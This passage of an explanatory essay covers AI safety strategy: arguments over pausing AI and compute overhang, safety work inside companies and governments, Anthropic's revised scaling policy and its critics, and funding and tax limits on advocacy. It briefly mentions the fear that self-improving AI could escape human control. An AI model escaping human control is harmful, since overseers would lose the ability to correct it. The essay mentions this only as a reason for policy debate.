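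In his late 2025 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander returned to the fear of losing to China. He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion mainly required companies to publish safety policies and test for dangerous abilities. People at AI companies told him complying might add 1% to the cost of training a model, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. Those costs would reduce the American advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about two times.

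His estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion about such laws. The estimate doesn't cover a pause, however. If the United States stopped alone for longer than its lead, China would catch up, as Alexander feared in 2022. That is still a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but it is a weak argument against modest rules or a treaty that binds both.

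### The build-up of unused computing power

Another objection applies even if every country stops together. AI improves partly because researchers find better methods and partly because chips become faster and cheaper. As Alexander explained in his Astral Codex Ten review of the 2023 debate, a ban on training larger models would do little to slow improvements in chips. When the ban ended, companies would rush to use several years of those improvements at once. Researchers call this a compute overhang. They would rather have gradual progress, which lets them find and fix problems in each system before a much more powerful one appears.

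A longer pause would allow a larger jump. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years. After a six-month pause, a company could train a model with about 19% more computing power for the same money, and after a four-year pause it could use four times as much.

A pause could avoid some of this by limiting chips too, or by ending in stages. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the debate, expected countries outside the agreement to catch up and create pressure to end the pause all at once. But AI companies now pay for much of the growth in advanced chips, so a long pause would probably reduce demand and slow that growth. No country has tried such a pause, so nobody knows which effect would be larger.

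The objection is more about when to pause than whether to. Some people favoured waiting until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced safe models to study. If China were two years behind at that point, the West could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. But nobody may recognize that moment or know the size of the lead. Grace had considered a similar argument for saving any slowdown for later, and thought it could go either way.

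Bostrom now holds a version of this view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom asked what would be best for people now alive, who will all die eventually without some great advance in medicine, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Grace had counted the hope of saving one's own generation among the field's less respectable motives, and Bostrom made it an explicit argument. But in a note to the forum version of the paper, he warned that he had left out the aim of minimizing existential risk. For someone who cares most about future generations, a few years' delay matters little if it makes extinction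 less likely.

### Slowing AI without the public

The arguments about races and computing power don't concern protests or petitions. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. In an interview that Reed wrote up, a researcher similarly estimated that it would take convincing fewer than ten chief executives and political leaders. Some people from the field were already working quietly to slow AI development in China. Jason Matheny urged Congress in September 2020 to restrict exports of the equipment for making advanced chips, and the US government imposed broad controls on chip exports to China two years later.

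Only some objections were about the public, such as the claim that ordinary people could not follow the argument. Grace replied that she had never had trouble explaining AI risk to strangers. A make-up artist at Sephora gave her an extended rant about it, and her driver in Santiago agreed excitedly. These are anecdotes, and she was not very confident in them. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that regulation would fail because voters like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases, and that the attempt would make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Grace answered that people outside that community could do the campaigning, since they had as much at stake.

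Belrose worried more about what would happen if the public did get involved. She predicted that deciding when to end a pause would become a culture war almost unconnected to the state of safety research. Grace thought that a poorly informed public could still be useful, because obstructing a technology takes much less understanding than building one. Public dislike had slowed genetic engineering even though most people didn't know how it worked.

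That is true if the aim is to slow everything, but clumsy rules may slow frontier companies less than the rest of the industry. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and other institutions that use AI in decisions about people to assess it for discrimination every year. Alexander argued in his 2025 essay that rules like these weigh most on small businesses and nonprofits that want to use AI, while the companies that train the largest models can easily afford to comply.

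## Working through companies and officials

Grace guessed that convincing ten executives could slow AI. If so, people worried about AI had good reason to work for those executives or advise them, and much of the field did. This inside strategy won concessions from companies and governments, but insiders had to behave in ways that were hard to combine with public protest.

### From a job to a law

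In this strategy, someone worried about AI takes a job at a frontier company or government office and earns the trust of colleagues by doing useful work. They use that trust to shape internal rules, such as which tests a model has to pass before release. They or their allies then offer the rules to lawmakers as a template for the whole industry. This step matters most, because a voluntary rule binds only the company that adopts it. Lawmakers can also answer a lobbyist who claims that a safety test is impossible by pointing to a company that already runs it.

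Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, is a well-documented attempt at all of this. It was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough in a dangerous field, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank because it did not yet know what safeguards such powerful models would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

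Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped the policy would make its own engineers build safeguards faster, since they could not launch a model without them. It also hoped competitors would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would show the evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. By the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, it hoped governments would have seen the danger and be ready to help. The plan relied on persuading engineers, executives and officials, and the public had almost no part in it.

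### The price of access

Insiders have influence only while people with power want to hear from them. To keep that influence, they usually have to be discreet, ask for things those people can accept, and avoid attacking them in public.

Working with the companies required more discretion as they began to sell products. From about 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about appearances. The employee said this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on work they can't publish. That could do more harm than censoring finished papers, because some worrying results would never be found.

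Groups outside the companies were under similar pressure. METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, can test a model before its release only if the developer cooperates. Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that public pressure would strengthen such groups, because companies facing a hostile public would want an independent evaluator's approval.

The need for access also kept demands moderate. An adviser who asks a minister for better safety tests will probably get another meeting, while one who asks for an end to frontier development may not. The field therefore put most of its political effort into testing and transparency, which companies could accept without giving up their plans. These policies are useful, but it is hard to get people to march for them. A safety researcher who did march would have been protesting against an employer, a source of data or a friend's company. Many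 insiders also feared losing access because of protests by strangers.

### What insiders won and what lasted

Transformer reported in late 2025 that safety researchers at frontier companies had persuaded their employers to give significant computing power to alignment research. That support matters because experiments on large models are expensive. In the best-known pledge of this kind, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to align superintelligence. But the team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power, and then joined Anthropic.

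The risk-threshold policies did better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated these and its other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act then began to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both Anthropic and GovAI trace these requirements partly to the companies' own policies. The last step of the inside strategy had worked, at least in requiring companies to have and publish a plan.

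The voluntary parts were less durable. By July 2026, companies were retreating from their safety pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Companies that had once broadly banned military work were also working with armed forces.

In government, insiders had three main successes:

- **The UK AI Security Institute.** Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It recruited leading technical staff from AI companies to test models, and other countries set up similar bodies.
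- **The US executive order.** President Biden signed it in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.
- **The EU's AI Act.** The law passed in 2024. Safety advocates working within regulatory bodies had championed its requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

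The British institute has lasted best and still tests frontier models in late 2026, though the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. Its American equivalent also dropped "Safety" that year, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The AI Act is harder to undo because it is a law, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

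Campaigners can fairly say that the field had no organized voters to defend these gains when governments changed their priorities, but it is far from certain that voters would have saved them. On the day he rescinded the AI order, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement, which had a mass movement behind it. The AI order was vulnerable mainly because a president can issue or repeal such an order with only a signature.

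### The charge of capture

Critics use "capture" for two accusations, one of which is that AI companies capture governments. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a strong reply to the claim that companies invented the danger, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular bill favours the company that drafted it.

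The other accusation is that companies capture the people who are supposed to keep them safe, most obviously through pay. Transformer puts the average computer science doctoral stipend at roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Equity can matter far more than salary. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a $1.5 trillion valuation, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company would have had shares worth $150 million. That employee would need unusual detachment to think clearly about whether the company should stop.

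Friendship may matter as much as money. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier company or in the same office. The same people also move between companies, evaluators and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR grew, and became head of safety at the US government's AI centre. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders can't easily check. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, said in the survey of 17 experts that it is hard for outsiders to trust stated motives that lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking. Daniel Filan, now a researcher at METR, compared the situation to one in which the founders of the three biggest oil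 companies were all extremely worried about climate change.

A safety team can be captured without any of its members changing their minds. If the researchers who object most strongly leave and the company hires people who object less, the team becomes more agreeable even though every member is sincere. Resignations are therefore ambiguous evidence. They show that some researchers won't stay silent for money, but they also leave the company with fewer internal critics.

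Critics add that safety teams improve a company's reputation whether or not they make its products safer, which they call "safetywashing". Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys" even though all of them are in the same race. Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls Anthropic's reputation a "veneer of safety" and says the company has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. Her criticism doesn't depend on the company corrupting its safety researchers.

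### What if the careful people stayed away?

Insiders reply that frontier companies will build the technology with or without them. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at these companies, people who worry less will decide how to train, test and release the models. A safety researcher who resigns may feel better, but the company can fill the job within weeks.

This argument is more convincing for an employee than for a founder, because a new company adds a competitor. Suppose three careless companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company then joins them, with the same chance of winning as each of the others but only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. If the others copy some of its precautions and their own risk drops to 18%,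 the overall risk falls to 16%. But if they hurry to stay ahead of the newcomer and their risk rises above about 23%, the overall risk is higher than it would have been without the careful company.

There is evidence for both effects. Competitors copied Anthropic's policy, but some of the 17 experts thought the world would probably be better off without the leading companies. Nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether founding it was a good idea.

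Insiders can also be especially credible witnesses. On 9 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by calls from chief executives for a slowdown. A stranger with the same opinion would have had a much smaller audience. Having worried people inside the companies brings this benefit only when they give up the discretion that got them there.

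Nate Soares, MIRI's president, partly accepts the insiders' argument. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he writes that he isn't sure what is right for someone who believes they can build a dangerous technology more safely than their competitors, but he thinks anyone who takes this on has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. By this standard, a careful company should be judged partly on how hard it tries to end the race.

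### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic is the best test of the inside strategy because people from the AI safety community ran the company. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

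Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". By showing that a company can build AI responsibly and still succeed, Anthropic would push its competitors to raise their own standards. He argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier, because competitors have less reason to copy one that is falling behind. The strategy therefore requires Anthropic to keep building models about as powerful as anyone's. The promise to pause was important because it set a limit on this. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to the company's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

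On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, the higher levels might require safeguards that no company could provide alone. A report by the research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

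The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promised to publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It will grade itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as binding. Outside experts will review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

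Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This race argument may well be correct, but Yudkowsky and Alexander had already made it in 2022, a year before Anthropic made its promise. The company says it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it reached the hardest thresholds. If so, its most important safety promise depended on a political change that it could not bring about from the inside.

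Critics were less forgiving. Pausing hurts a company most when competitors are close behind, so a promise that lapses then offers little protection. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new text makes a firm commitment to safety only if Anthropic is in the lead, and includes no check that a model must pass before release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and that some had concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, describes a vicious circle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments again.

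### "Not a safe AI company"

CAIS made its disagreement with Anthropic much more public on 18 November 2026, when it released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic first sold shares to the public the next day, raising more than $81 billion in the largest such sale ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The statement's signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests.

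More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Soares, Elmore, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Huw Price, one of the founders of CSER. The founders and leaders of some of the field's oldest organizations were now publicly attacking a company the field had helped create. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of opinion within AI safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed too. So did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. These people presumably had different reasons for disliking Anthropic.

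Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. This view follows from the worry about racing, even though Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. If the greatest danger is an AI that improves itself, the most dangerous company may be the one closest to building it, even if it is also the most careful. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of keeping safety and people at the centre of its work.

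Amodei had already given a fuller defence in October, in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weakened policy. Amodei answered that many of these followed from a strategy the company had held for years, and that the sacrifices it had made for safety far outweighed them. He cited its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, its strict biological safeguards, its delay in releasing the Mythos model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

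Calvin's list also included a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. After a version leaked to the press, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that officials had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for. Quietly sending a draft to a few offices is ordinary in inside lobbying, but it meant that many of Anthropic's allies first saw the terms in a leak. Amodei conceded that the company could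 have handled it better.

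## Donors, tax law and the shortage of money for advocacy

An AI company can pay its safety researchers out of revenue, but a campaign has nothing to sell, so it needs donors. For years, most of the charitable money in AI safety came from one married couple, who mainly funded research and training. US tax law also gave donors reasons to avoid lobbying.

### One foundation

According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. They rely on Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a funder and adviser they co-founded, to find and recommend grants.

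Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites a figure of only about $9 million for total spending on the field in 2017. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the early money went mainly to training programmes and new research centres, because the field lacked both talent and a clear strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient Giving handles AI governance, wrote in 2021 that people did not even agree on whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. A campaign would have had no obvious policy to demand, though by 2023 Muehlhauser tentatively favoured several policies.

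This was a judgment about AI rather than a general dislike of activism. Open Philanthropy was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which presses cities and states to allow more housing. Many academics already believed that zoning rules made housing more expensive, but hardly anyone was organizing around the issue. In AI, by contrast, the experts had not settled on a remedy.

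The field stayed dependent on the same donors as it grew. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI*, Benjamin Todd estimated in January 2025 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, credits Coefficient Giving with about $400 million in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the total for the funders it lists. Some of that money came from other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year.

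### Reputation and caution

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he argues that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. A project had to be both good and obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

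The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. Habryka was also an interested party, since Good Ventures had stopped funding his organization.

Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024. Todd's list of these areas includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high schools, and rationalist organizations such as LessWrong and MIRI. Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants. When Open Philanthropy shared the news, it apologized to the affected groups for the surprise and admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

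Moskovitz thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. Defending controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He also mentioned anxiety about retribution for his national political work.

Muehlhauser had already answered similar complaints from Habryka in late 2024. He wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had rejected a particular grant were wrong. Good Ventures had said it was the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He thought the shortage was of good projects rather than money, and that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available. But he also said that these donors declined most of his team's recommendations.

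Both men may be partly right. If the largest donor is known to avoid a type of project, people who could start one will often do something else, and grantmakers will then see few good applications. In October 2025 Good Ventures loosened the restriction, saying it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

Habryka's account may help explain why so little money went to campaigns once the public was paying attention. A requirement that grants be obviously low-risk would especially hurt protest groups, since no organizer can guarantee how a crowd will behave. His account cannot explain why the field avoided the public before 2023, because the change he describes came later.

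Some critics suspect a conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. One of these critics thought both men were sincere, but that such ties might make it easier to trust AI companies and harder to see the point of pressuring them. Muehlhauser's own views don't fit that pattern well. He wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that senior staff at groups his team funded criticized the companies too rarely.

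### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Many American AI safety groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. In return, the charities may not support or oppose candidates, and they may lobby only within limits.

By default, lobbying must be an "insubstantial" part of a charity's activities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has never defined exactly what that means. According to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax advisers consider lobbying safe if it makes up 3–5% of a charity's activities, including work by unpaid volunteers.

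A charity can swap this vague rule for one based on spending by filing a short form. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out the formula. The charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20% of the first $500,000 of its spending on its charitable purposes
- 15% of the next $500,000
- 10% of the next $500,000
- 5% of anything above that, up to an overall limit of $1 million

A charity that spends $4 million a year may therefore spend up to $350,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $125,000). Grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to press lawmakers about legislation, may make up only a quarter of that limit (Political Law Briefing, 2026), or $87,500 for this charity.

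| Charity's annual spending | Limit on all lobbying | Limit on appeals to the public | Appeals as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 5% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | $43,750 | 4.4% |
| $4 million | $350,000 | $87,500 | 2.2% |
| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 1.5% |

The charity in the example could hire two or three lobbyists but perhaps only one organizer. If it goes over a limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its tax exemption if its lobbying averages more than 150% of the limits over four years, according to the IRS.

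The limits cover only attempts to influence legislation, so they matter less for public campaigns than they first appear to. A charity can spend as much as it likes telling people that AI may kill them, or protesting outside a company's offices, as long as it isn't campaigning for or against a specific law. The spending test also counts only money, so volunteers who phone Congress use very little of the allowance. PauseAI US is itself a 501(c)(3) charity. Tax law discouraged donors from paying for campaigns about particular bills, but it doesn't explain why so few charities tried to organize the public.

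### Why foundations prefer charities

Groups can instead register under section 501(c)(4), which lets them lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not their main activity (Congressional Research Service, 2010). However, their donors get no tax deduction.

Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups cost donors more because they aren't deductible. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity in 2026. The first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, isn't deductible. Deducting the other $975,000 saves 35% of that amount, or $341,250, in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. At the same cost, the donor could give a 501(c)(4) group only $658,750. The group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the charity.

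A private foundation, typically funded by one family or company, pays a tax on any money it spends on lobbying, according to a regulation published by FindLaw. It can support a 501(c)(4) group's other work, but it must monitor how the group spends the grant. Donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend grants, often can't give to these groups, and neither can many employers' gift-matching programmes. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that such rules put about 38% of US giving out of reach.

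Tax law makes it expensive and inconvenient to fund lobbying, but donors could still choose to do so. Many organizations run a charity for research and education alongside a 501(c)(4) group for lobbying, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies Congress on AI.

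### Researchers and advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe tried to measure how US AI governance staff were divided between research and advocacy. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that was running out of money. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He went through organizations' websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people mostly by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. Managers and support staff were divided between the two groups. He left out technical alignment researchers, government employees, most professors, and organizations that mainly recruit or raise funds.

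Many of these were quick judgments, and he did not publish the list of names, though he offered to share it privately with people he trusted. He also had an obvious interest in the answer. But the result does not depend much on the doubtful cases. He excluded his own staff of ten because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and counting them all as researchers would raise the ratio to 4. After allowing for researchers who also brief officials, he still found nearly three researchers for every advocate.

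The right ratio of researchers to advocates is harder to determine. Green-Lowe compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand, but a crew with one carpenter and five surveyors will not build many houses. The comparison holds only if advocates do the main work and researchers just help them. That is roughly true of passing a bill, but researchers can also reduce risk directly, for example by designing the tests that a government institute runs. The count is also a poor measure of public mobilization, because it leaves out volunteers and includes lobbyists who never address the public.

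Green-Lowe blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. Across five major AI safety funders, he counted the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and only five with political experience, again nearly four to one. He suspected that researchers find it easier to see the value of research. But the similarity of the two ratios doesn't show which caused the other, since a funder that had already decided to support research would tend to hire people who could judge it. His complaint is more convincing as a warning that these funders were poorly equipped to tell a good lobbying proposal from a bad one. Some seem to have noticed the gap, since Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025 and Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy expert that June.

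The former Center for AI Policy employee separately estimated from publicly listed grants that less than 2% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do. With an allowance for unreported grants, the best guess was about 2.5%, or $20 million of perhaps $800 million a year. This estimate is the basis for the common claim that advocacy gets under 3%.

The true share could be much higher. The employee's range was 1% to 15%, and a broader definition that included public education would raise it further. Searches of public grant databases can also miss grants. Another writer found only three policy grants among Coefficient Giving's 158 AI grants for 2025, but a reader pointed out several large ones that the search had missed. Still, the imbalance is clear. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave $36.6 million to one technical research group, Redwood Research, more than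 the $20 million estimated for all direct advocacy.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lasted about two years. Its main proposal was a licensing system for the most capable AI models, with independent audits, clearer liability for harm and emergency powers for the government. Green-Lowe estimated that this would cost the government roughly $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. The group also promoted more modest ideas, such as whistleblower protections and better cybersecurity at AI companies.

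The group's staff held 406 meetings with congressional staff, about four a week. They gave eight briefings in Congress and organized an event where researchers showed officials some of the dangers of AI. Congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. The group endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. Congress did not pass the group's licensing system, and the former employee admitted that nobody really knew how much difference the group had made.

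It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, had supported it several times, but most of the field's large donors had turned it down. People who knew it offered three explanations.

The group made mistakes of its own. It hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee at first blamed funders' general opposition to advocacy, but gave these mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders.

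Funders set a very high bar for advocacy because they feared that a weak group would use up the little time congressional staff have for AI, or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Research seemed less dangerous, because bad research usually just wastes money. The employee thought these were good reasons to be careful, but that the funders had been too careful. AI was becoming a political issue anyway, and the group had deliberately built relationships with both parties.

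The employee also pointed to the way the field trained people, in addition to the funders' backgrounds and their demand for measurable results. The field had more than ten fellowships for researchers but none that led directly into advocacy. Experienced advocates were therefore scarce, which made the funders' high bar even harder to meet.

Grantmakers rarely publish their reasons for rejecting an application, so outsiders cannot tell how much each of these mattered. But the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation is evidence against a blanket refusal to fund advocacy. That group covered a wide range of AI issues, including harms that AI already causes, while the Center for AI Policy spoke bluntly about catastrophe and wanted licensing. Open Philanthropy may have been more comfortable with moderate lobbying than with ambitious demands. The Center for AI Policy's closure was also discouraging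 for anyone planning protests, because the group had mostly held polite meetings with officials and still could not pay its staff.

### Who pays for advocacy in 2026

AI safety has far more money now. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gives these estimates for six of the largest or newest funders:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
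| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

If the forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share of the six funders' total giving will fall from about 76% to 57%, even though its own giving will more than double. The forecasts are rough and may count some money twice. Coefficient Giving warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. It also wants to depend less on its main donor, and has told potential new donors that they could fund areas that Good Ventures is "not well-positioned to support".

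The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most reliable large donor to campaigners. It has supported PauseAI, the youth-led group Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the fund, has priorities that include speed limits for AI development, off-switches and committees with the power to veto dangerous projects. The fund's giving has not grown with that of the other large funders. It gave nearly 7% of the six funders' total in 2025 but is likely to give less than 2% in 2026.

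The Future of Life Institute has its own lobbying arm, which it can afford partly because of a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It has rarely funded other 501(c)(4) groups, though it gave a fairly large grant to Encode.

Some of the newer money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its AI safety programme focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards. These donors have a financial interest in continued AI development, so they are unlikely to fund campaigns for a pause.

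Lightcone Commons is a surprising new funder because Habryka announced it and Moskovitz is among its first donors, along with Tallinn. It plans four grant rounds a year and combines several evaluators' recommendations using the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That could give unusual projects more chances at funding, though its $20 million is small compared with Coefficient Giving's budget.

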